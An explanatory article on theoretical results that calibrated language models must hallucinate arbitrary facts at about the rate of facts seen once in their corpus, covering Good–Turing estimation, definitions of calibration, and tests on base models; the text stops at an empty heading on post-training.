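# Theoretical results that calibrated language models must hallucinate

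## What the results claim and the terms they use

A language model is a program that learns from a large collection of text, its training corpus, to produce similar text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models. These models sometimes generate plausible falsehoods, which researchers and the press call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report that in May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

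*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) showed that such errors would remain even if every statement in the corpus were true, so they are not only a result of models repeating mistakes in their data, as is commonly thought. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody had for lunch. A model that reproduces the statistics of its corpus well must generate falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. The proof does not depend on the model's internal design, so changing the architecture does not affect the result.

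Kalai and colleagues illustrate the claim with birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear there exactly once, we should expect the model, before any further training, to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The percentages refer to mentions, not people. In a corpus with 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, for example, 20 million might each concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, while Einstein's birthday accounts for thousands of the rest. The one-off statements help estimate how many birthdays the corpus missed altogether, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model goes wrong on those missing birthdays. The 20% figure applies to questions that arrive in the same proportions as the mentions. Questions about famous people alone would produce far fewer errors, and questions about obscure people far more.

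Kalai, then at Microsoft Research New England, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech posted the first result as a preprint in November 2023. It appeared in the proceedings of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, in June 2024, so it is cited with either date. In September 2025 they published a generalisation with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, which Kalai had joined. It derives a similar bound from a link between generating text and classifying statements as valid or invalid. Unlike the first paper, it also covers questions put to the model and allows the model to answer "I don't know". *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version under a new title in April 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives more prominence to a second argument, that the usual tests of language models reward guessing.

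Kalai and Vempala use "factoid" for an arbitrary, plausible piece of information that may be true or false. A true factoid is a fact, and any false factoid the model generates is a hallucination, however confidently or cautiously it is worded. Some researchers instead define a hallucination as any output without support in the training data. Kalai and colleagues observe that the lower bound is the same under either definition if the corpus has no errors, because a corpus of true statements cannot support a false one. In both papers, Kalai and his co-authors assume an error-free corpus for the sake of argument, and they expect the errors in real corpora to cause more hallucination.

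### Texts, probabilities and the two stages of training

In the theorems, a language model is a probability distribution over texts, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible text. A working model computes the probability of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. The two descriptions are equivalent because multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text.

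The same model can predict text or generate it, but success means something different in each case. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. When a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", that is a good prediction, because people often write sentences like this. But if a model generates such a sentence from scratch, the sentence will almost always be false.

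Kalai and colleagues do not regard token-by-token generation as the root cause of hallucination. One might blame it because, once a model has generated "Adam Kalai was born on", only a date will fit. But human speakers also produce one word at a time, and the argument applies to any method of fitting a distribution to text, regardless of the order in which it generates words.

The fitting happens in pretraining, the first stage of training. Write p for the distribution from which the corpus comes and p̂ for the model. Pretraining adjusts p̂ so as to minimise the cross-entropy,

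L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p,

which is the average, over texts from the true distribution, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each. A text to which the model gave a high probability adds little to this loss, an improbable one adds a lot, and a text with probability zero makes the loss infinite. Suppose that a certain sentence ends one way in 75% of cases and another way in 25%. A model with exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0.56 (in natural logarithms). A model that splits them evenly has a loss of 0.69, and one that puts 99% on the commoner ending has a loss of 1.16. The lowest loss goes to the model whose probabilities match the frequencies, and backing the favourite too heavily costs more than not having a favourite at all.

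The same rule applies to a person whose birthday the corpus does not contain. In natural text, "was born on" is followed by a date and hardly ever by an admission that the writer doesn't know it. Nothing in the corpus favours one date over another, so the model minimises its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over all 365. When it generates a sentence, it picks one of those dates and is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues found in their *Nature* article that adding many "I don't know" answers to the corpus would not resolve most hallucinations, since their bound allows for a corpus with plenty of such answers.

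Pretraining yields a base model. Developers then refine it in post-training, which has aims other than imitating the corpus. A widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers steer its further training. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, lists reducing hallucinations among the important goals of post-training, for instance by getting the model to express uncertainty. The chatbots that the public uses have gone through post-training, but the lower bounds concern the base models they are built on.

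### Dawid's weather forecaster

A model that "reproduces the statistics of its corpus well" is called calibrated, a term from forecasting. The statistician A. P. Dawid explained it in 1982 using the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

Calibration is a weak requirement. As Kalai and Vempala point out, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, even though the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster who always predicts correctly whether it will rain is calibrated too. Kalai and colleagues describe two even weaker requirements. One is that the average forecast over the whole year matches the overall frequency of rain. The other is that the average forecast matches the frequency of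 rain on days when the forecast exceeds a fixed threshold. Their 2025 bound relies only on the second.

For text, statements take the place of days. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with a probability of one in a million occur in natural text with an average frequency of one in a million. This is the probability that a statement appears, not the probability that it is true. Minimising cross-entropy pushes a model towards this kind of calibration. If the model gave some group of statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, so a flexible model should have little miscalibration left by the end of pretraining.

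### Three models that never err

Some models plainly never err, and a proof that models must err has to account for them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Vempala (2025) gave a rough statement of the theorem and immediately remarked that it "can't be true", because a model could answer "I don't know" all the time. A model that picks a random text from an error-free corpus and repeats it word for word also makes no errors. Neither does a model identical to the true distribution p, since p gives no probability to falsehoods.

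The model that repeats its corpus is a poor model of the distribution. It gives probability zero to every true sentence missing from the corpus, and because such sentences can occur, its cross-entropy is infinite. It is also miscalibrated. In the birthday example, it puts all of its probability on statements from the corpus, but only about 80% of new statements from the same source would be among them, so its miscalibration is about 20 percentage points. The theorem's bound is the share of facts seen once minus the miscalibration and some small corrections. Here that is about 20 − 20 = 0, so the model can be free of errors without contradicting the theorem.

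A model that always answers "I don't know" is also miscalibrated, and by a wider margin. If 5% of the answers in natural text are "I don't know", the model gives that answer 95 percentage points too often.

The true distribution, p, is perfectly calibrated and has the lowest possible cross-entropy, but Kalai and colleagues note that matching it would take a prohibitively large corpus. For birthdays, the corpus would have to cover every person about whom the source might ever produce a statement, because known birthdays don't help predict missing ones. A learning procedure could still fill every gap correctly by luck, so Kalai and Vempala prove their theorem about procedures that turn a corpus into a model and do not claim that every calibrated distribution errs. For any such procedure, the resulting model errs at the stated rate with high probability (99% in the simplest version), where the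 probability is over which facts are true and which of them appear in the corpus.

### Neither a truism nor a claim of inevitability

Language models commonly give every possible string of text some positive probability, so any such model will obviously generate a falsehood eventually. This fact is uninformative because the probability might be one in a trillion, too low for any user to see the error. Kalai and Vempala make this point on their first pages and conclude that the rate of falsehoods is what matters.

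The rate in their bound depends on the kind of fact. For posts about who ate what, where and when, they imagine that half appear only once in the corpus, so a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of what it generates on the subject. The capitals of countries all appear repeatedly, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong. In *When calibration goes awry*, the abstract of a conference talk, Kalai says the estimate is also small for references to papers, although language models are notorious for making those up. The cause of invented references must then lie largely elsewhere, perhaps in the models' limited capacity.

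Readers have often taken the results to mean that language models will always hallucinate. The phrase "must hallucinate" in the 2024 title invites this reading if one overlooks the word "calibrated". heise online's *OpenAI Paper*, a news report on the 2025 work, says that even OpenAI now considers hallucinations impossible to eliminate. Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a library guide for students, states that hallucinations are inevitable and lists the 2025 paper first in its references.

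Kalai and Vempala write in their introduction that the bound "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post that accompanied the later paper, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception and replies that models can abstain when uncertain. The same list includes the statement that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A hasty reader may well have confused this with the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but a system that abstains on unanswerable questions can have less than 100% accuracy without ever stating a falsehood.

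Kalai and colleagues support the denial by describing a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It answers the questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It outputs "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The system is very limited, so the example shows that hallucination can be avoided in principle, but not how much a broadly useful model would have to give up to avoid it. Vempala went further in his talk, saying he saw no reason why post-training could not, in principle, reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

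The theorem rules out a model that learns arbitrary facts from a limited corpus, stays calibrated and still avoids falsehoods about the facts it has missed. Kalai and colleagues accept the loss of calibration, writing in the *Nature* article that models after alignment, the part of post-training meant to make them behave as intended, should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". Measurements that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023 are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint the curves, caution that a multiple-choice test measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

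## The Good–Turing estimate of facts never seen

A corpus contains evidence of how often facts missing from it will come up in future documents. Suppose that each document states one fact and that all documents are drawn independently from the same source. The missing mass is the probability that the next document states a fact found in none of the documents so far. This differs from the number of missing facts, because one missing fact that is likely to be mentioned can contribute more to the missing mass than a thousand that are very unlikely to be.

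The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. Suppose that, in a corpus of ten documents, fact A appears four times, B twice, and C, D, E and F once each. Four facts appear once, so the estimate is 4/10, which means the next document has about a 40% chance of stating a new fact. For facts in training data, Kalai and Vempala call this the MonoFacts estimator, and its value is the monofact rate.

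### Turing, Good and the Enigma codes

In the Second World War, the encryption key for the German navy's Enigma machine included a three-letter sequence. The operator picked it from a book that listed all such sequences in random order, but people tended to land on the same entries repeatedly, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Alan Turing had a sample of sequences already used and wanted to know how likely it was that the current, unknown one was among them. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000), attribute this story to I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

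Good published the analysis after the war, with Turing's permission, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). He writes about animals instead of codes and gives Turing "a very large part of the credit" for the paper. A naturalist catches N animals, with n₁ species caught once, n₂ caught twice, and so on. Dividing the number caught of each species by N gives a poor estimate of its frequency if the species is rare, and gives zero for every species not caught. Good's formula gives all the species caught r times a combined probability of about (r + 1)nᵣ₊₁/N. Setting r to zero gives n₁/N as the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species.

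In the ten-document example, setting r to one gives facts C to F a joint probability of 2 × 1/10, or 20%, although they take up 40% of the documents. Facts seen once are on average rarer than their share of the sample suggests. Setting r to two gives B a probability of zero, because no fact appears three times. To avoid such absurd results, Good smooths the sequence n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on before applying the formula. He adds that the results are more applicable the larger n₁ is. The four facts seen once in this example are far too few for a reliable estimate.

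Geneticists use the missing mass to estimate how many more genomes they must sequence to explain a given share of genetic variation, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Language model builders adopted the method long before the current generation of models. McAllester and Schapire explain that a model of English should reserve some probability for words missing from its sample, since no sample contains every word. The hallucination bound concerns what happens when a model reserves probability for missing facts in the same way.

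### Why facts seen once reveal facts never seen

The Good–Turing estimate can be computed by leaving out each document in turn and checking whether its fact appears in any of the others. If it doesn't, the fact would have been new to someone who had read only the other documents. The estimate is the fraction of documents for which this is true. Among the ten documents here, it is true only for those stating C, D, E and F, so the estimate is four in ten. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses the same leave-one-out argument to extend the estimate to continuous data, where every observation may be different.

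The algebra is short. Write pᵢ for the probability that a document states fact i. The fact is absent from all n documents with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and when it is absent it adds pᵢ to the missing mass M. On average, then,

E[M] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The fact appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n documents could be the one that states it while the other n − 1 state something else. Summing over all facts gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate G:

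E[G] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only in the exponent. Subtracting one from the other leaves

E[G] − E[M] = Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

No term in this sum is negative, so on average the estimate is never too low. On average it is also too high by at most 1/n, because n times the sum is the expected total probability of the facts that appear exactly once, which cannot exceed 1. With 10,000 documents, the average overestimate is at most 0.01 percentage points.

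The derivation holds for any number of facts and any distribution of their probabilities. The small excess arises because leave-one-out compares each document with only the n − 1 others, and a slightly smaller corpus omits slightly more.

### How close the estimate comes

These averages are taken over all the corpora that the source could have produced. Anyone with a single corpus needs to know how far its estimate may be from its own missing mass. Replacing one document changes the number of facts seen once by at most two, so it cannot change the estimate much. But it could sharply increase the missing mass by removing the only mention of a fact that the source states often.

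McAllester and Schapire dealt with the jump by showing that a fact with a high probability is almost certain to be in the corpus anyway. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the estimate and the missing mass is no more than

2/n + √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) × (1 + 2 ln(3n/δ)).

For 99% confidence and 100 million documents, this comes to 0.017. For 10,000 documents it comes to slightly more than 1, which is uninformative because both quantities lie between 0 and 1. They also had a tighter limit on how far the missing mass could exceed the estimate, but left open whether a similar limit held in the other direction. The hallucination bound requires a limit in that direction because it has to rule out a corpus with many facts seen once and little missing mass.

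McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, supplied it. The missing mass is a sum with one term for each fact, and the terms are not independent. If fact A is absent, the documents that might have stated it stated other facts, which makes those likelier to be present. This dependence works in the proof's favour: the terms tend to offset each other, so any limit of this kind that holds for independent terms holds here too. The remaining difficulty is that the terms differ enormously in size, and McAllester and Ortiz showed that the standard inequalities for independent sums are too weak to handle this. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, simplified the argument and improved one of the constants. For any ε above zero,

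P(M > E[M] + ε) ≤ exp(−nε²) and P(M < E[M] − ε) ≤ exp(−1.92nε²).

Kalai and Vempala bound the gap between the missing mass and the estimate by adding the distance of the missing mass from its average, the distance of the estimate from its own average, and the 1/n between the two averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n). At 99% confidence, this bound is 0.073 for 10,000 documents and 0.0007 for 100 million. If the estimate is 20%, the missing mass lies between about 13% and 27% for the smaller corpus, and between 19.9% and 20.1% for the larger one.

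The error is usually well below these guaranteed limits. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the mean squared error of the estimate between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for the least favourable distribution. For 10,000 documents, that gives a root mean squared error of about 0.008, which means that much of the 0.073 comes from the proof's loose bounds.

All of these results limit the difference between the estimate and the missing mass, but they barely constrain the ratio between the two when both are tiny. Suppose that 100 million documents yield an estimate of 0.00001. The guarantee allows an error of 0.0007, so the missing mass could be anywhere from zero to about seventy times the estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator gets the ratio right for every distribution, however large the sample. This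 matters little for hallucination, because a missing mass below 0.1% forces hardly any errors.

### Why facts seen once stay common in a large corpus

Berend and Kontorovich (2011) observe in *The Missing Mass Problem* that, for any fixed distribution, the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows. Kalai and Vempala therefore ask whether a corpus that covers most of the web would leave very little out. They reply that public meeting notes and similar posts contain unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else. They also point to power-law distributions, in which a constant fraction of the entities often appears exactly once even as the dataset grows.

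In a power law, the k-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/kˢ, where the exponent s sets how quickly the probabilities fall. Zipf's law, the best-known case, describes word frequencies in a text and has an exponent close to 1. If s is above 1 and the list of facts is infinite, the share of a corpus's distinct facts that appear only once approaches 1/s as the corpus grows, and the missing mass shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1/s − 1). The expected counts for two exponents and two corpus sizes are as follows.

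| Exponent s | Mentions in the corpus | Distinct facts | Facts seen once | Share of distinct facts | Share of mentions (the estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10,000 | 5,300 | 4,800 | 91% | 48% |
| 1.1 | 100 million | 23 million | 21 million | 91% | 21% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 138 | 69 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 100 million | 13,800 | 6,900 | 50% | 0.007% |

As a corpus grows, the share of distinct facts that appear only once stays constant, as Kalai and Vempala say of entities. But the Good–Turing estimate divides the number of these facts by the total number of mentions, and that ratio falls in both cases. With an exponent of 1.1, it falls so slowly that a corpus 10,000 times as large still misses about a fifth of future mentions. With an exponent of 2, it drops a hundredfold over the same growth, making the hallucination bound too weak to matter in practice. Power laws therefore support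 a high rate of forced errors only for kinds of fact with a very long tail, in which rarely mentioned facts make up much of what people write. Gossip about private individuals could well fit this description, but the capitals of countries do not.

### Independent draws, and facts instead of sentences

The derivation multiplied probabilities across documents, which is valid only if the documents are independent draws from one source. Web pages often copy each other. If a corpus included a second copy of every page, every fact would appear at least twice and the estimate would fall to zero, although the corpus would cover the same facts. A long register of births causes a milder version of the problem, because its entries enter the corpus together or not at all. The source must also stay the same over time. A corpus collected this year cannot show how often people will mention the birthdays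 of children born next year.

The Good–Turing estimate must be computed by counting facts, not sentences. "Marie Curie was born on 7 November 1867" and "Curie's birthday is 7 November 1867" are two sentences that state one fact. Almost every long sentence in a corpus is unique, so counting sentences would give an estimate close to 100%. That would be a correct estimate of the chance that the next sentence is a new string of words, but not of the chance that it contains a new fact. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by assuming that each document contains at most one fact and that a given function extracts it. Anyone who applies the estimate to a real corpus has to build that function, and every paraphrase it fails to match can make a repeated fact look like several facts that each appear once.

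### What removing duplicates does to the count

Developers of language models work to remove duplicates from their corpora. Kalai and Vempala mention this as one reason why a large corpus may contain many facts that appear only once. But removing duplicates can also destroy the link between facts seen once and facts never seen, which the Good–Turing estimate relies on.

Suppose the four documents stating fact A in the ten-document example have identical wording, as do the two stating B. A filter that keeps one copy of each text leaves six documents, with each of the facts A to F appearing once. The estimate rises from 4/10 to 6/6, but the probability that the next natural document states something new hasn't changed, because the corpus still covers the same six facts. Fact A, the most common, now looks as rare as F. Dividing by the original ten documents gives 6/10, which is still higher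 than the estimate before filtering.

100% is the right answer for the filtered stream if the filter also rejects every later document that repeats an earlier one, because each document it accepts will then be new. In natural text, however, people go on mentioning A.

In the case of the mirrored website, removing duplicates helps, because deleting the second copy of each page restores the original corpus and with it the correct estimate. Removal does harm when the repeated texts came from independent writers who happened to choose the same words, and filters that compare wording cannot distinguish these texts from copies. Mentions that phrase a fact differently mostly pass through such a filter and still count separately. Formulaic statements, such as a name followed by a date of birth, are the most likely to be removed, and they are also the standard example of an arbitrary fact.

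Counting facts before filtering, with known copies set aside, would avoid the problem. Counting them in the finished training corpus gives at best an upper limit on the share of facts that were rare in the original text. Deliberately repeating training examples distorts the estimate in the opposite direction, because it lowers the number of facts seen once without adding new facts.

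## What calibration means for a model that generates text

A model trained on a corpus that misses 20% of future mentions will make errors if it also gives the missing facts about as much probability as they have in natural text and cannot tell which candidates are true. Kalai and Vempala express "about as much probability" as a form of calibration, which compares the model with natural text one group of factoids at a time.

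Write p(y) for the probability that a natural document states factoid y, and g(y) for the probability that a document generated by the model does. Put all factoids with the same g(y) into one group, and replace each p(y) by the average for its group. Kalai and Vempala call the result a coarsening of p, because it preserves the total for each group and discards the differences within it. The model is calibrated if g equals this coarsened distribution. Its miscalibration, Mis, is the total variation distance between the two. This is half the sum of the absolute differences, or the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Since g is constant within each group, it reduces to

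Mis = ½ Σ |p(B) − g(B)|,

where the sum runs over the groups B, and p(B) and g(B) are the total probabilities of a group.

Suppose four factoids have true probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0), so the fourth is false. The model (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) has two groups, the first two factoids and the last two. The true probabilities average 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, which matches the model, so it is perfectly calibrated. It hallucinates 10% of the time. The model (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has the same groups and never hallucinates, but each of its four probabilities differs from the group average by 0.1, so Mis is 0.2. The table shows other models for the same four factoids.

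| Model | Coarsened true probabilities | Mis | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0) | 0 | 0% |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) | 0 | 0% |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 25% |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 10% |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 5% |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0% |

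Two of the calibrated models make no errors, but both treat the third factoid differently from the fourth. If the corpus mentions only the first two, a learner could do this only by luck. If the learner gives both unseen factoids the same probability, it can hallucinate less only by becoming less calibrated, as in the last three rows. The calibrated model in the fourth row puts only half of the missing 20% on falsehoods, because one of its two unseen candidates is true. With 99 false factoids instead of one, it would spread the 20% over a hundred candidates and hallucinate 19.8% of the time.

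### Adaptive bins

Grouping factoids with exactly equal probabilities works badly for real models, which rarely give two factoids the same probability. If the calibrated model's probabilities change slightly, to (0.401, 0.399, 0.101, 0.099), each factoid is in its own group, so nothing is averaged and Mis jumps from 0 to 0.1. Under this definition, almost any model that differs from the true distribution would count as miscalibrated.

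Kalai and Vempala therefore pool factoids with similar probabilities into bins. They rank the factoids from least to most likely under the model and close a bin each time the running total passes another 1/b of the model's probability, where b is the number of bins. With ten bins, the factoids at 0.099 and 0.101 share a bin, their true probabilities average 0.1, and Mis drops to 0.002. The bins are adaptive because their boundaries depend on the model. A bin may contain billions of rare factoids or a single very common one. Bins of equal width on the probability scale would put nearly all factoids into the lowest bin.

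Too few bins also distort the measure. With a single bin, Mis is the model's distance from the uniform distribution, which is 0.3 for the perfectly calibrated model (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Kalai and Vempala write that Mis is zero exactly when the model is calibrated, but this holds only with enough bins. Their hallucination bound is valid for any number of bins fixed in advance, though a poor choice makes Mis larger and the bound weaker.

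A version of the bound also holds with different bins. In an appendix, Kalai and Vempala use bins that each span a fixed ratio of probabilities, for example all those within about 10% of each other. They can then apply the simple formula with p(B) and g(B) to whole bins, but they must also subtract that 10% from the bound.

### Meanings, not tokens

Researchers had usually measured the calibration of language models on tokens, by checking whether words predicted with a probability of 30% come next 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala use trigram models to show that this kind of calibration implies nothing about the rate of hallucination. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it, using the frequencies in its corpus. After "born on", it gives each date a probability equal to how often that date follows those two words, whoever the sentence is about. Its token probabilities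 are naturally calibrated, yet hallucination was not a major problem for trigram models, because they mostly generate gibberish and so state few plausible falsehoods.

A model can also assign the correct probability to a fact while misjudging how often each wording of it occurs. Suppose that natural text states Marie Curie's birthday with "was born on" 60% of the time and "her birthday is" 40% of the time, and that a model reverses these proportions. Its probabilities for the sentences are wrong, but their total, the probability of the factoid, is correct. The error doesn't count under the definition because g(y) is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that state y.

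That sum makes Mis hard to measure. The number of ways to phrase a fact grows exponentially with the length of the text, so nobody can list them all. The true frequency p(y) is also unknown, and estimating it for a fact that appears once in a billion documents would take many billions of documents. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring calibration over meanings may be intractable, and suggest testing their theory on artificial data in which each fact has one standard description.

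### Calibration at a single threshold

Kalai and colleagues replaced Mis with a weaker quantity, δ, in their 2025 bound. They define it for texts, so p and p̂ are again the probabilities that the source and the model give to a text x. Let E be the set of plausible texts that contain an error, |E| their number, and A the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

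The threshold 1/|E| comes from a classifier built from the model. The quantity δ compares how often the model generates texts whose probability under the model exceeds this threshold with how often such texts occur naturally.

In the earlier example, the model only repeats its corpus of 100 million birthday statements. Suppose the source covers 50 million people. With 364 wrong dates for each person, there are about 18 billion possible errors, so the threshold is one in 18 billion. Every statement in the corpus has a probability of at least one in 100 million and is therefore in A. The model generates nothing else, so p̂(A) is 1. If the corpus covers 80% of future mentions, p(A) is 0.8 and δ is 0.2.

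Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor can easily estimate δ by comparing the share of texts above the threshold in a sample of natural texts with the share in a sample of generated ones. The natural texts should be ones the model has not trained on, because if the repeating model were tested on its own corpus, every text in both samples would be above the threshold and δ would appear to be zero. The auditor also needs to know |E|, which is easy to determine for birthdays in a fixed format but not for open-ended text.

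The formula for Mis gives δ if there are only two groups, A and everything else. Merging groups lets errors cancel. For example, a model that mentions Einstein's birthday far too often and Curie's far too rarely can have a δ of zero if both statements lie above the threshold. A bound that subtracts only δ therefore requires a weaker form of calibration than one that subtracts Mis.

### Why minimising the loss should make δ small

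Kalai and colleagues argue for a small δ by imagining a simple adjustment to the model. Multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, leave the other texts alone, and divide everything by the new total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. That total is 1 + (s − 1)p̂(A). The cross-entropy loss of the adjusted model is

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)p̂(A)).

The middle term appears because natural texts fall in A with probability p(A), and each of them gains a factor of s. The last term is the cost of dividing by the new total. Differentiating with respect to s gives

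L′(s) = −p(A)/s + p̂(A)/(1 + (s − 1)p̂(A)),

which at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A). The size of this derivative is δ. If δ is not zero, the loss has a slope at s = 1, and a slightly larger or smaller factor would lower it. A model at a minimum of the loss, within a class of models flexible enough to include such adjustments, must therefore have a δ of zero.

Suppose that a model generates texts in A 90% of the time, but such texts make up 80% of natural text. The best correction multiplies their probabilities by 4/9 and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1, which brings the model's share down to 80%. This reduces the loss by 0.044 per text in natural logarithms, while the loss on a page of text is in the hundreds. In general, the possible reduction is at least 2δ², where δ is the gap between the two shares, so a δ of 0.01 may allow a reduction of only 0.0002. The argument therefore holds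 only if training picks up quite small improvements.

A low loss alone would not be enough. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates in less than 1% of its outputs, but its loss per document is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, higher than the ordinary model's, which is small compared with the total loss for a long document. The model is badly miscalibrated, and training would at once make the obvious correction of lowering the probability of "yay". Training limits δ by making easy corrections like this one.

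### Where the argument can fail

The adjustment applies to whole texts, but a working model can only change the probability of the next token. To make texts in A rarer, it has to lower the probability of each token, starting with the first, according to how likely that token is to lead to a text in A. It can do this only if it can predict what kind of text it will produce before it has produced any. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, analysed this requirement for a related form of calibration over meanings. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss, and that a model able to predict its own answers needs only a small additional circuit to make the adjustment. They assume that pretraining finds every easy adjustment, and have partial theoretical support for this.

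Overfitting is another way a model can end up miscalibrated. The derivative is of the loss on the source, but training minimizes the loss on a finite corpus. The model that repeats its corpus has the lowest possible loss on that corpus and still has a δ of 0.2. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care only about the share of correct labels, and some of those classifiers are severely overconfident.

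The overall δ can also be small even when δ is large for a particular kind of fact. If statements about birthdays make up 0.1% of all texts, even getting them completely wrong adds at most 0.001 to the overall δ. A bound on errors about birthdays needs a small δ among birthday statements, but correcting those statements brings less benefit the rarer they are in the corpus. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a model should still be calibrated on a subset of texts if it can easily recognise which texts belong to the subset. They do not expect calibration on questions unlike the training distribution, such as those in TruthfulQA, which tests for common human misconceptions.

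### Measurements on base models

In 2023, OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on questions with four options. Each answer was a single token, A, B, C or D, so the probability of a token was also the probability of a meaning. This made calibration easy to measure, but it left open whether base models are also calibrated when they answer in their own words.

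Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. For each question, they drew 50 answers from the model and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They used another language model to group the answers to factual questions. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If the model is calibrated, the largest group is right for 70% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%.

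Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a full sentence. This included models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with model size.

Base models were poorly calibrated in mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their most common answer to a GSM8K problem was then almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples, so the models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted poor calibration in this case, because a model that needs to reason cannot predict its answer in advance. To test this explanation, they trained small add-ons to five Qwen models to output the distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where the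 add-on's output was close to the true distribution, the model was also well calibrated. The failures occurred when models wrote out their reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

A smaller comparison supports the claim that calibration in base models goes beyond wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reworded questions to Llama 2 and found that averaging over the rewordings hardly improved the base model's calibration, which was already good on individual phrasings. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

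This is good evidence for the mechanism behind the bounds, but it does not measure Mis or δ. The test by Nakkiran and colleagues uses only the most common answer to each question, while Mis covers everything the model might generate. The test does show how calibration and hallucination can occur together. If a base model scatters its 50 answers for an unknown birthday over many dates, its confidence and accuracy are both low, so it passes the test even though nearly all its answers are false. Most of this evidence also concerns short answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes calibration over meanings in long, multi-step answers as an open question that earlier work had not addressed.

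### What post-training changes

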